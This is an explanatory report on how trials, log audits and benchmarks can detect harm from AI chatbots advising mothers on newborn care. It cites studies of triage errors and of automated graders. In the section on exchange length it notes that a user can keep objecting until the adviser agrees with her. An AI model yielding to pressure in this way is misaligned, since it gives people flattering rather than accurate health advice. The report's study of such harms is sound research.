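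These figures assume that researchers randomise each woman separately and that everyone in one group uses the service. Partial use and randomising by clinic both raise the numbers steeply. Ronen and colleagues planned CHV-NEO, a Kenyan trial of texting between mothers and community health workers, which randomised 20 health facilities and the communities around them. They calculated that they needed 7,200 births for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 21.0 deaths per 1,000 to 10.3. Individual randomisation would have required about 4,700. On the trial's planning assumptions, CHV-NEO could reliably detect an increase only if deaths rose to about 37 per 1,000.

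### The rule of three

Some harms are so distinctive that a control group is hardly necessary, such as a baby poisoned by a home remedy that a chatbot recommended. If a trial of 2,500 users records no such case, the risk may still not be zero. If each user's risk is *p*, the probability that none of them is affected is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁰. That probability is 5% when *p* is about 3 divided by 2,500, or 0.12%, and higher when *p* is lower. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk at about 3/*n* when there are no events among *n* users.

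Among 10 million users, a risk of 0.12% would mean 12,000 people harmed. A trial would need 30,000 users with no cases to bring the limit down to one in 10,000, and even then the service could harm 1,000 of the 10 million.

The rule of three also assumes that the researchers would have found every case. If they would have found only half, the limit doubles. The open question in the Bangladesh trial elicited no reports of violence. Applying the rule to that result would have given a reassuring limit, but one that was valid only if the question could detect every case.

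It does not work for ordinary newborn deaths, because some babies die in any large trial and the advice may have had nothing to do with their deaths. Judging whether the advice contributed to those deaths requires a comparison between groups.

### Combining deaths with other outcomes

A composite outcome, which counts anyone who has at least one of several bad outcomes, gives a trial more events from the same number of births. Perinatal death is itself a composite of stillbirth and early newborn death. In the control group of Mobile WACh NEO, 50 newborns were admitted to hospital and 38 died, so "death or admission" would have covered up to 88 babies. At that group's rates, a trial would need about 5,000 births per group to detect a 50% increase in deaths, but only about 2,100 to detect a 50% increase in the composite.

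Part of this gain is illusory. Schultes classifies 34 of the 50 admissions as babies whom staff kept in after the birth, and phone advice to the mother can't have caused those. The larger problem is that good advice sometimes leads to hospital admission. Suppose an adviser wrongly reassures the parents of ten sick newborns who would otherwise have gone to hospital and recovered. Four of the babies die at home and six get better. The composite then counts four deaths instead of ten admissions, which makes the adviser look beneficial.

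A composite for detecting harm should contain only outcomes that bad advice makes more common, such as death and arriving at hospital in a critical condition. Excluding other outcomes leaves fewer events, which reduces the statistical power researchers gain from using a composite. As with an index, they would also have to report each part separately.

### Measuring delay instead of death

A trial can also measure an intermediate outcome, a step between advice and death. Delayed care is the obvious choice, and measuring it can greatly reduce the number of births a trial needs. In a hypothetical population, one newborn in five develops a danger sign, and a fifth of those babies' mothers wait overnight before seeking care, so care is delayed for 4% of all newborns. If an adviser raised that to 6%, a trial could detect the change with about 1,900 births in each group.

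If one in 50 of the additional delays is fatal, newborn deaths rise from 24 to 24.4 per 1,000. A trial would need about 2.3 million births in each group to detect that increase. No trial of phone advice will be that large, so researchers can learn about this kind of harm only by measuring the delays.

The drawback of an intermediate outcome is that it is informative only to the extent that it is linked to the final one. *Effectiveness of a home based counselling strategy on neonatal care and survival*, a trial in rural southern Tanzania, tested visits by volunteers who advised families on newborn care. More mothers breastfed immediately in the areas with visits (42% against 35%), but newborns were no more likely to survive. The odds ratio for death was 1.1, with an interval from 0.9 to 1.2.

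Earlier care-seeking may also fail to save a baby if the care is poor. Schultes read the accounts of infant deaths in the Mobile WACh NEO control group and noted that many described mothers who sought care appropriately but struggled to get adequate treatment. Hickmon, Udren and colleagues (2025), in *Voices from the Mobile WACh NEO Trial*, analysed interviews with 55 women who had received the texts. One described a doctor who pushed her around during the birth and handled her baby roughly. Where care is poor, an adviser that delays it could cause fewer deaths than expected, and a trial of the same adviser near a good hospital might produce a different result.

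These gaps matter less for detecting harm than for proving benefit. A claim that a service saves lives needs evidence that fewer people died. But if a service makes parents wait longer to seek care for a sick newborn, its operators should want to stop that even if a trial can't measure the effect on deaths.

CHV-NEO's secondary outcomes include the share of illness episodes with danger signs in which the baby was taken to a clinic. The team also planned to record the share of all babies whose mothers reported a danger sign. This helps because texts can change which symptoms mothers regard as dangerous. If the adviser taught mothers to ignore fever, the share with a reported danger sign should fall. For babies who died, nurses and doctors would judge whether the critical delay was in deciding to seek care or came later. None of these measures gives the number of hours a mother waited, which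 would be the most useful figure.

### Enrolling babies at higher risk

A trial can also enrol people for whom the outcome is more common. In Schultes's analysis, low-birthweight babies were about 4.4 times as likely to die as others, which implies a death rate of nearly 6%. To detect a 20% increase in deaths, a trial of these babies alone would need about 7,000 in each group, compared with 27,000 if it enrolled all newborns from the same clinics. But only 5% of the babies had a low birthweight, so the researchers would have to weigh nearly 270,000 newborns to find enough. Many of the smallest also die in hospital, where phone advice has little influence.

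First-time mothers are easier to find, since they made up a third of the women and researchers can identify them during pregnancy. Their babies were roughly twice as likely to die as other babies. A trial restricted to first-time mothers would still need about 18,000 women in each group, and its results might not apply to experienced mothers, who may be more confident about disregarding a bad answer.

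Planners also need to check the risk figures they rely on. Schultes writes that 74% of the deaths were among low-birthweight babies. If so, more than a fifth of those babies died, which is hard to reconcile with a relative risk of 4.4. That relative risk would put low-birthweight babies' share of the deaths at about 20%, so the 74% may be the share among babies of normal weight. A trial planned around the higher figure would be far too small.

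### Routine records and a census of births

Large trials are expensive because researchers follow each mother individually. In CHV-NEO, researchers planned to get data on deaths from the electronic system in which Kenya's community health workers already register pregnancies and record home visits. They would extract anonymous records for all 7,200 births and interview only about 2,000 of the mothers.

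Using these records creates a risk of bias, because the health workers who answer the mothers' texts also record the deaths. Texting might help them hear about deaths they would otherwise have missed, which would make the service look dangerous only because its records were better. Or a worker who had told a mother not to worry might be slow to record what happened next. Ronen and colleagues expected to lose touch with more women in the control group, and expected women who dropped out to have worse outcomes. They planned a second analysis that estimates the missing deaths, but such estimates depend on data from families who stayed in contact.

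CHV-NEO also has a safeguard that the Bangladeshi trial lacked. An independent board would examine the deaths halfway through, with thresholds for both benefit and harm. The thresholds are deliberately strict at that stage, to avoid stopping the trial over an early excess of deaths that is due to chance. On the trial's assumptions, deaths in the texting areas would have to be roughly double those in the control areas to reach the threshold for harm.

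The trial began in January 2024 and was due to end in June 2026, according to DecenTrialz's *CHV NEO community based digital communication to support neonatal health*. A later copy of the registry entry, TrialX's *CHV NEO community based digital communication*, still lists it as recruiting. Neither gives results.

An even larger study, *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025), measured the effect of cash payments on infant deaths in Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly gave $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households in villages chosen at random from a total of 653. Years later, surveyors asked families across the area about every birth and death, and recorded over 100,000 births. Among households that received money around the time of a pregnancy, 48% fewer babies died before their first birthday.

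Even with 100,000 births, the comparison had less statistical power than it might seem. Only about a third of households qualified for the money, and the benefit faded quickly for babies born more than three months from a payment, so the main effect could not appear in most of the births. The effect was also very large. Edward Miguel, one of the researchers, told Lambert (2025), in *Cash payments cut infant mortality in rural Kenya by half*, that a child's death is still relatively rare in Kenya despite the high rates. An earlier trial of cash payments in Rwanda recorded two child deaths among recipients and 13 in the control group, but Walker and colleagues note that even this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

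For each child who had died, the surveyors also conducted a verbal autopsy, which is a structured interview with the family about the symptoms and events before the death. Software then assigned a probable cause. A study of an adviser could use such interviews to separate deaths after a delay at home from deaths in the delivery room, which would remove much of the random variation that weakened Mobile WACh NEO. The software or doctors assigning causes would have to work without information on which group the family was in.

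A census years later is cheaper than following 100,000 pregnancies, and families rarely forget a child's death. But they are much less likely to remember which chatbot they consulted that week or what it told them. Researchers studying a public chatbot would also have to get some villages to use it more than others and sustain that difference over tens of thousands of births.

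## Advice that differs by user and by model version

The Kilkari trial tested one known set of recordings, but a trial of a conversational adviser tests thousands of different conversations as a single treatment. Some conversations may help and others may do harm, and a comparison of group averages combines their effects.

### What varies

The risk of a chatbot's advice depends partly on who uses it, because users choose the questions. In the pilot of MATRI, the Indian WhatsApp chatbot, Jha and colleagues found that about a third of the messages mentioned a specific symptom or condition. Such questions are riskier to answer than general ones. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the chat histories of ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and used a language model to grade the replies in 15,555 health conversations. The model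 rated 33% to 48% of conversations about symptoms or existing conditions as high-risk, depending on the country, but only 8% to 12% of those about general health information. A trial that enrols healthy, curious women will therefore test a safer mixture of advice than a trial of the same software that enrols mothers of sick newborns.

*Designing an LLM-Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People with Depression* (2025) points out that a language model's replies may differ considerably between users and between conversations. Two mothers with the same worry may get different answers because one mentioned her baby's age, because they wrote in different languages, or because the software chooses its words partly at random. On MATRI's test questions, the chatbot recognised 91% of the cases that needed care when asked in English and 86% when asked in Assamese.

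Exchanges also vary in length. Among women who wrote to MATRI in their first two weeks, the median was three messages and the mean 5.3, because a minority wrote far more than the rest. In a long exchange, each answer depends partly on what came before, and a user can keep objecting until the adviser agrees with her.

The model version also changes. "Version" here means the model together with its instructions, reference material and safety filters. Jha and colleagues ran their main tests with GPT-4-Turbo, but the service went live in January 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its design lets the operator switch to newer models. Staff reviewed conversations every week and recommended changes. A woman who joined in March may have used a noticeably different adviser from one who joined in June, and neither used the version used in the main tests.

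### One name for many treatments

The effect of a treatment on a person is the difference between her outcome with it and her outcome without it. This definition assumes that the treatment has only one version. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, puts this as "There are no other versions of the treatment". It gives smoking as a case where the assumption can fail, since the risk of lung cancer may depend on the type of cigarette. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding". Some mothers who start stop within weeks, others continue for months, and some add formula, so starting has no single effect on a baby's weight.

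Randomisation still works when a treatment has hidden versions, but it answers a narrower question. If a share *w*₁ of the people offered an adviser get one kind of advice, which changes their outcome by *e*₁ on average, a share *w*₂ get another kind, and so on, the trial estimates

average effect = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + *w*₃*e*₃ + …

A trial of a conversational health adviser measures the effect of offering that adviser to the participants during the trial. The result applies to other users, or to the next version, only if the mix of advice stays about the same.

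Suppose a trial scores newborn care on a 100-point scale. The adviser raises the score by 2 points for 95% of users, but gives the other 5% bad advice that lowers it by 20 points. The average effect is a gain of 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 0.9 points. The researchers would report a small benefit, even though 500 of every 10,000 users would be much worse off.

The result is also fragile. If a software update, or a season with more sick babies, doubled the share of users who got bad advice to 10%, the average would fall to 0.90 × 2 − 0.10 × 20 = −0.2 points. The trial's result, though correct for the mixture it tested, would not apply to the adviser people were using a year later.

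### Looking behind the average

Researchers can compare the worst outcomes in each group as well as the averages. Suppose the control group's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so that 2.3% of them fall below 30. If the 5% who lose 20 points are otherwise typical users, 3.8% of the adviser group will fall below 30, even though that group's average is higher. A trial would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase in very low scores, and about 2,200 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the rise in the average.

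This works only when harm pushes people to a level that few others reach. If the users who lost 20 points had started at 70, they would end up at 50, in the middle of the control group. The comparison would also show only that more people had done badly, not which of them the adviser had harmed.

Even a perfect trial usually can't show how many people a treatment harmed. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) shows that trial data can only put lower and upper limits on this share, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. Suppose 80% of mothers with a sick newborn seek care promptly without an adviser and 82% do so with one. The adviser may have persuaded two more mothers in every hundred to go promptly and harmed nobody. Or all 20 who would have delayed may have gone promptly because of the adviser, while 18 who would have gone promptly delayed because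 of it. Both possibilities fit the data, so the share harmed could be anything from zero to 18%.

Information about the mothers can narrow this range. Suppose half of them are first-time mothers, and prompt care falls from 84% to 78% in that half but rises from 76% to 86% in the other half. Leaving aside sampling error, the adviser must have harmed at least 6% of the first-time mothers, or 3% of all the mothers, while the upper limit is still 18%.

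*Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses* (Desai, Pieper and Mahaffey, 2014) calls a subgroup proper if it is defined by something the treatment cannot influence, such as a woman's language or whether she has given birth before. Comparing proper subgroups reveals harm when it is concentrated in one of them. In the 100-point example, suppose a tenth of the users write in Assamese and everyone harmed is among them. Half of those users lose 20 points and half gain 2, so their average falls by 9 while everyone else's rises by 2. If the bad advice is instead spread evenly across languages, both groups gain 0.9 points on average, and comparing them does not reveal the harm.

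Subgroup comparisons also need many more people. Desai and colleagues describe a cancer trial that needs 120 patients in each group to detect an overall effect, but 449 to detect that the treatment works in only one half of the patients.

Researchers most want to examine the mothers whom the adviser told to wait when their babies needed care. These mothers are an improper subgroup, because membership depends on what happened after randomisation, and they have no counterpart in the control group, where nobody had such a conversation. Comparing them with the whole control group would mean comparing sick babies with mostly healthy ones, so the adviser will look dangerous even if nobody followed its advice. Researchers could instead use only the control mothers who report a sick baby, but this can also mislead, because advice can change what a mother regards as sick.

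Other improper subgroups can also hide harm. Hirji and Fagerland (2009), in *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, give the example of heart disease trials that compare the severity of chest pain only among survivors, which leaves out the patients who did worst. An analysis restricted to women who kept using an adviser could miss harm in the same way, because a woman whose baby became gravely ill after a bad answer may never open the app again.

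Researchers can partly solve this by having every woman type her first question before the software randomly assigns her to the adviser or a nurse's phone line. The question is then a baseline characteristic, so they can compare everyone who asked about a feverish newborn, whichever service replied. They can also give the control group's questions to the adviser afterwards, without sending anyone the answers, to see which would probably have drawn a dangerous reply. This works only for first questions, because later ones depend on earlier answers.

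### Sampling and grading conversations

Unlike Kilkari's call records, a conversational adviser's log contains the user's questions and the replies she read, so experts can look for dangerous answers without waiting for anyone to come to harm. But there are usually far more conversations than experts can read.

MATRI is a good example of how to evaluate a chatbot with few experts. To test whether it recognised urgent cases, its developers' partners wrote 150 patient profiles and labelled each one as an emergency, a case needing care the same day, or neither. The team turned each profile into a question in three languages, giving 450 tests. The chatbot advised seeking care in 131 of the 135 emergencies (97%), but understated the urgency in 14 of those 131. It advised seeking care in only 80% of same-day cases. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this difference. Same-day cases matter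 for delayed care because a mother can easily put off a trip that does not seem urgent.

Real conversations were harder to check. Among 781 questions from users of an earlier service, the chatbot's first safety screen sent 17 to a prewritten warning or refusal. Three experts reviewed all 17 and agreed with 15, including all four emergency warnings; they judged the other two to be unnecessary refusals. But reviewing these 17 could not reveal emergencies the screen had missed. The experts also rated 59 ordinary answers. Even if none of those had missed an emergency, the true rate of missed emergencies among such answers could have been as high as 5%, by the rule of three.

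The team used a second language model to judge the answers to all 781 questions. An early version of this judge agreed with the experts only 68% of the time. It marked answers down for expressing uncertainty and treated guidelines specific to India as errors. The team then gave the judge the guideline passages behind each answer and had it check the answer against them, which brought its ratings closer to the experts' views. However, an answer that matches its passages can still be dangerous if the passages left out a danger sign.

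The experts did not always agree with each other either. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement on correctness averaged 0.45 between two experts rating the same answer and 0.31 between the judge and the experts. For quality of communication, the figures were 0.14 and 0.045. The judge's ratings were usually close to the experts' on the three-point scale, but when most answers are acceptable, this is little evidence of how well it rates the rare dangerous ones. A judge like this is more useful for comparing versions across hundreds of answers than for deciding whether a particular mother got safe advice.

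Automatic flags can make better use of experts' time, as long as the experts also read some unflagged conversations. For example, software might flag 2,000 of 100,000 conversations as possibly dangerous, and experts might read 500 of those and 500 of the rest.

| Part of the log | Conversations | Experts read | Dangerous answers found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 500 | 50 | 200 |
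| Not flagged | 98,000 | 500 | 1 | 196 |

If the experts had read only flagged conversations, they would have missed about half of the estimated dangerous answers. However, the estimate for unflagged conversations depends on a single conversation, and its 95% interval is about 5 to 1,100 dangerous answers.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, used both kinds of sample to audit 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by a company that employs several of the researchers. Software flagged possible mentions of suicide or self-harm, and clinicians read the flagged conversations that the chatbot's safety filter had missed. In three of them, a user needed crisis information and did not get it. Clinicians also read a random sample of 600 conversations. Six involved suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot had given crisis information in all six.

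The team calculated from this that failures occur in at most 0.5% of all conversations, but only 1% of the sampled conversations carried the risk. All six of those were handled successfully, and with so few cases, the 95% interval for the failure rate among conversations that carry the risk extends to 46%. Audits of maternal advisers should therefore report missed danger signs as a share of the conversations that contained a danger sign.

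Graders also need to know who was asking. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had their judge grade about 5,700 of the conversations twice, the second time with a summary of what the user had revealed in earlier chats. With the summary, the judge rated as high-risk roughly a quarter of the conversations it had first rated as safe. Advice on fasting or heavy lifting, for example, may suit a healthy adult but not someone recovering from surgery. The figure is uncertain because no clinician checked the ratings, and a list of illnesses may bias the judge toward finding danger. But it is plausible that a user's history reveals additional risks, and a grader who sees one message at a time would miss them.

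### From a risky answer to a follow-up call

Expert grades can identify risky answers, but researchers have to contact users to learn whether they acted on them. They could select conversations that experts graded as risky and others on similar topics graded as safe, then phone both sets of users a few days later. Interviewers who did not know the grades would ask each mother when she first noticed the symptom, what she gave the baby, and whether and when she left for a clinic.

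The log makes these questions easier to answer because the interviewer can ask about a particular evening and the mother doesn't have to remember the advice. But someone has to be able to match the conversation to a phone number. The university researchers working on MATRI received only data without identifying details, which protects users' privacy but means the operator has to make any follow-up calls. And if a grader finds that a mother has been told to ignore a danger sign, staff have to call her at once. The call may save the baby, but researchers can then no longer tell from the outcome what the answer alone would have done.

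Follow-up calls can show how often people act on bad advice, but they are less able to show how often the advice changed what people did. A mother who describes a mild fever is more likely to be told to wait, and also more likely to wait whatever the advice. Comparing her with a mother who described a limp, feverish baby would exaggerate the influence of the advice. The fairest comparison is between mothers who wrote nearly identical messages but got different answers because the software chose its words partly at random. A very large log might contain enough such pairs.

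### What the logs leave out

A log contains only what users typed. If a mother writes that her baby feels warm and does not mention that he has stopped feeding, an expert reading the log may well grade a reassuring reply as correct. The person typing may also not be the patient. Hameed, Umar and colleagues (2026) gave a maternal health chatbot to 48 pregnant women in Lahore, Pakistan. Their paper, *Koyi Sawaal Nahi Hai* ("I have no questions"), reports that families shared phones, relatives often mediated women's use of the chatbot, and many women were reluctant to ask questions.

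Some women never appear in the log. In the MATRI pilot, nearly four-fifths of the women sent no substantive message in their first two weeks. Parina Anand's *Building Agency Among Women Through a Pregnancy Care Chatbot* describes tests of a similar chatbot by ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that works on Kilkari. Three of ten women asked nothing even when staff suggested topics. One of them, pregnant for the third time, said she felt shy and had "never asked questions". Anand reports that women who had been through several pregnancies without major complications asked little, even when they had a risk factor such as an earlier caesarean. Women who ask nothing can't get a wrong answer, but having the chatbot may have made them less likely to ask a nurse, and a log wouldn't show this.

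A conversation that stops is just as hard to interpret. The mother may have felt reassured, left for the hospital, run out of credit or handed the phone back to her husband. Researchers often remove such conversations before analysing a log. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) examined 10,535 conversations with a chatbot in Nepali. The researchers excluded 1,785 in which the user filled in a form about herself and left, and 357 in which the chatbot was inactive. Those exclusions are reasonable in a study of answer quality, but a study of harm should count a woman who came with an urgent question and got no reply.

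The same study set aside messages such as "OK, I will do it" as trivial, and the MATRI team filtered out bare acknowledgements. But such a message may be the only sign in the log that a user meant to follow the advice. Researchers studying behavioural harm should keep these messages and phone some of the people who sent them.

### Women who wrote more

Researchers with a message log and a set of outcomes can compare heavy users with light users, but the comparison can mislead. Peng and colleagues made this comparison for the 2,470 women in Mobile WACh NEO's message group who completed follow-up. They counted how many texts each woman sent to the nurses before giving birth and checked whether she breastfed within an hour afterward. Each additional text per day was associated with lower odds of early breastfeeding (adjusted odds ratio 0.62, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.86).

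Overall, 72% of the mothers breastfed early. An odds ratio of 0.62 for one additional text per day would lower that to about 62%. But one additional text per day is a large increase, since the median woman sent one every four days. The expected difference in early breastfeeding between women at the 25th and 75th percentiles of texting frequency is only about three or four percentage points.

The link between texting with nurses and lower rates of early breastfeeding is more likely to come from confounding by indication than from the texting itself. People in trouble use a service more, which can make the service appear to cause their bad outcomes. Women with difficult pregnancies had more to ask about, and they were also more likely to have complicated births, after which hospital staff often separate mother and baby. Peng and colleagues adjusted for clinic, age, schooling, marital status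 and first pregnancy, but not for complications.

This kind of confounding can have a very large effect. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 newborns, 100 are ill. Half of the ill babies' mothers and a tenth of the well babies' mothers consult a chatbot. Whatever it advises, 40% of the ill babies and none of the well babies are admitted to hospital. Among the 140 users' babies, 20 are admitted, or 14%. Among the other 860, 20 are admitted, or 2%. The chatbot has no effect on admissions, yet its users' babies are six times as likely to be admitted. Anand met a woman who had miscarried twice and was asking questions on YouTube because she feared losing another pregnancy. Because women like her are already at higher risk, almost any source of advice they use would look dangerous.

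Confounding by indication does not explain every detail of the Kenyan result. The link was strong among women the researchers classed as low-risk (odds ratio 0.42) and almost absent among first-time mothers (0.94). However, the low-risk group excluded only first-time mothers, premature births and women with symptoms of depression, so it could still include many difficult births. The link appeared only in the Nairobi clinics, which suggests that local hospital practices contributed to it.

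Peng and colleagues also consider whether mothers who doubted the breastfeeding advice wrote more often to question it. In interviews after the trial, though, women especially appreciated that advice. The result could also be due to chance, because the team tested 11 outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, although the p-value of 0.004 would just pass a strict correction. Information on early breastfeeding was also missing for about 15% of the women.

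The trial's randomised comparison found no significant difference in outcomes. This is better evidence on whether the service itself did harm, but it can't exclude harm to a few heavy users, just as an average gain of 0.9 points can hide a loss of 20.

Correlations in logs can also make a service look more effective than it is. Women learned about 0.4 more danger signs for each additional text they sent per day. The nurses may have taught them, or the women who wrote more may have been keener to learn from the start. Either way, the number of messages can help predict who is in trouble. If a woman suddenly begins writing several times a day, a nurse has good reason to phone her.

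### Randomising users between versions

Peng and colleagues suggest randomly assigning women to different amounts of the service. An operator can do the same with versions of the software. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk conversations rose with each main ChatGPT model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. But people used the models at different times, and they may have asked harder questions as they came to trust ChatGPT. Logs can't separate this from the effect of the model, but randomising users between two versions in the same month can. Randomising would not correct for the researchers' scoring method, which rates each conversation by its riskiest reply. A model that encouraged longer conversations would therefore score worse even if its individual replies were equally safe.

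MATRI's operator ran such a comparison. From 27 February 2026, its software randomly assigned new users either to the language-model version or to an older system that matched questions to known topics. Each version had about 15,000 users with two weeks of follow-up. Similar shares of women wrote at least one substantive message, 21.4% with the language model and 20.2% with the older system. However, the language-model group sent more messages per woman (1.14, compared with 0.73 in the older-system group).

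Women may have written more because the answers were useful, or because they had to ask again. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that more messages are not evidence of better health behaviour or outcomes. The increase could even mean more harm. Women in the language-model group sent 376 messages about specific symptoms per 1,000 users, compared with 239 in the other group. If the older system answered 2% of such messages dangerously and the language model 1.5%, the language model would be safer per answer but would give 5.6 dangerous answers per 1,000 users instead of 4.8. Researchers should therefore count harms per person randomised, including people who never wrote, rather than per message.

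Comparing versions has practical advantages over comparing an adviser with nothing. The operator controls which version each person gets, so the groups stay more separate than when researchers can only encourage people to use a public chatbot. Both groups leave logs, so experts can grade the two sets of answers without knowing which version produced them. If researchers also follow up the users, they can learn which version leads to longer delays in seeking care. *Building a Maternal Health Chatbot*, by Xu, Jha and Gottron, describes an early plan for the MATRI comparison that included self-reported health behaviour as well as engagement.

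A trial that compares two versions of an adviser can't show whether either is better than no adviser. Suppose mothers delay care for 4% of newborns without an adviser, 6% with the old version and 5% with the new one. The trial would correctly find that the new version is safer, and the operator might advertise an improvement even though both versions were doing harm. If both gave the same bad advice equally often, the trial would find no difference. The same limit applies to *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial that randomised 81 people among three versions of a nutrition chatbot, because every group had a chatbot.

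Two trials could in principle show together that a new version is better than no adviser. The first would show that the old version is no worse than no adviser, and the second that the new version is better than the old one. This works only if the old version is the same in both trials and the trials enrol similar people with similar questions. An operator that wants to use this method has to keep the old version running unchanged, which may be impossible if another company supplies the model and withdraws it.

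## What studies of AI health advice have measured so far

Some studies of AI health advice only grade the answers. Others give the advice to people and record what they choose, what they later say they did, or how their health turns out. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people who consult an adviser, 200 have an emergency. If the adviser plays down 8% of the emergencies, 16 people get a dangerous answer. If half of them follow it, and half of those who do would otherwise have gone to hospital, the advice delays care for four people.

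Grading answers can supply the 8% figure, but the other figures have to come from studies of people. Each of the main studies so far has lacked something needed to detect harm. An Oxford experiment randomised people to language models but did not require them to be ill. A South African study followed women with real symptoms but had no control group. A Kenyan trial had real patients and a control group, but the software advised clinicians rather than patients.

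### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing how urgently it told people to seek care, as reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 case descriptions and entered each in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as lack of transport, and whether a friend had said something misleading about the symptoms. In each of its 960 answers, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

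In the best-known result, the software played down 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 answers), advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. All 64 answers came from two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. In an extra test of four classic emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, none of the 128 answers understated the urgency. The 52% therefore applies to two conditions and is not the share of all emergencies the software would miss. For harmless complaints, 65% of its answers were too cautious, though it sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

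The test's instructions were also unlike a real conversation, because they required a single letter for the level of urgency and told the chatbot to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic version of the same 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They tried both the original wording and a doctor-checked rewrite in a patient's voice, and had the models answer either with a letter or in their own words. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then sorted the free answers into the four levels of urgency.

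| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right level, all 60 cases | Emergencies played down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's voice | Free | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's voice | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

The last column covers only the four descriptions of asthma and ketoacidosis. In the row with 50%, every answer counted as an error told the patient to be seen the same day. The scale has no level for "today", so the grading models recorded this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free answers to the patient's wording also made the next step conditional, for example by telling the patient to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high.

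The format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with an asthma case of their own, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that three of five models each chose emergency care in at most 6 of 25 runs when they had to pick a lettered option, but recommended it every time when they could answer freely.

None of these percentages is a trustworthy estimate of how often a chatbot misses emergencies, and the replication doesn't show that the advice is safe. A scale that doesn't separate "tonight" from "tomorrow" can't detect the delay that matters most for a newborn. Graders who see only a single answer also can't tell whether conditional advice is useful to the person receiving it. "Go now if his temperature is above 38" may be good advice for a mother with a thermometer and useless to one without. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose tests in which the model may ask questions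 and gets scripted answers, which would at least show what it finally recommends.

The official answers are also open to dispute. The doctor who checked a sample of the free answers rated 20 of 23 as safe. But the same doctor's view of the right urgency fell within the official range in only six of 15 contested cases. A benchmark can therefore count a disagreement between doctors as a mistake by the software.

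*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) covered very little maternal health. According to its supplement, none of the 39 scenarios, including the extra ones, involved an obstetric emergency or a sick newborn. One concerned a sleep-deprived new parent with suicidal thoughts. The banner that offers a crisis line appeared in none of the 32 answers to that scenario, which is worrying because new mothers do experience suicidal thoughts.

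OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The January results are a poor guide to what American users of the health feature now read, because the tested model, a "thinking" version of GPT-5 mini, is out of date. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* states that free users got GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. OpenAI released the health feature more widely to American users only in July, according to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

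### What newer benchmarks add

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* graded 150 answers to patients' questions about breathing problems from each of three more recent models. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. Among the 50 high-risk questions, the shares were 8%, 16% and 22%, respectively. All three developers have since released newer models.

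The overall rate for each model depends on how many emergencies the researchers included. A third of these questions were high-risk, probably a far higher share than in ordinary use. The high-risk figures are more useful, but the 8% rate comes from only four of 50 answers, and its 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 19%.

Other benchmarks combine many qualities in one score. OpenAI's HealthBench grades answers in realistic conversations against criteria written by physicians, covering accuracy, communication, completeness and whether the answer sends people for care when it should. On a version for professional use, GPT-5.4 set up for clinicians scored 59.0 and answers written by physicians scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, which also notes that OpenAI built the test. A combined score can hide harm,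 as the indices in the PROMPTS trial could, because fuller explanations can offset a missed emergency.

*mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026) presents a benchmark closer to maternal advice. Its 25,949 questions on maternal, newborn, child and reproductive health come from seven expert-written sets and are meant to resemble what a nurse-midwife asks while treating someone. A frightened mother may leave out the most important symptom, which a midwife would know to report, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that mothers get good answers.

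### Members of the public with a chatbot

The Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when ordinary people ask LLMs for medical advice. Between August and October 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave most of them two written medical scenarios each. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. For each scenario, participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

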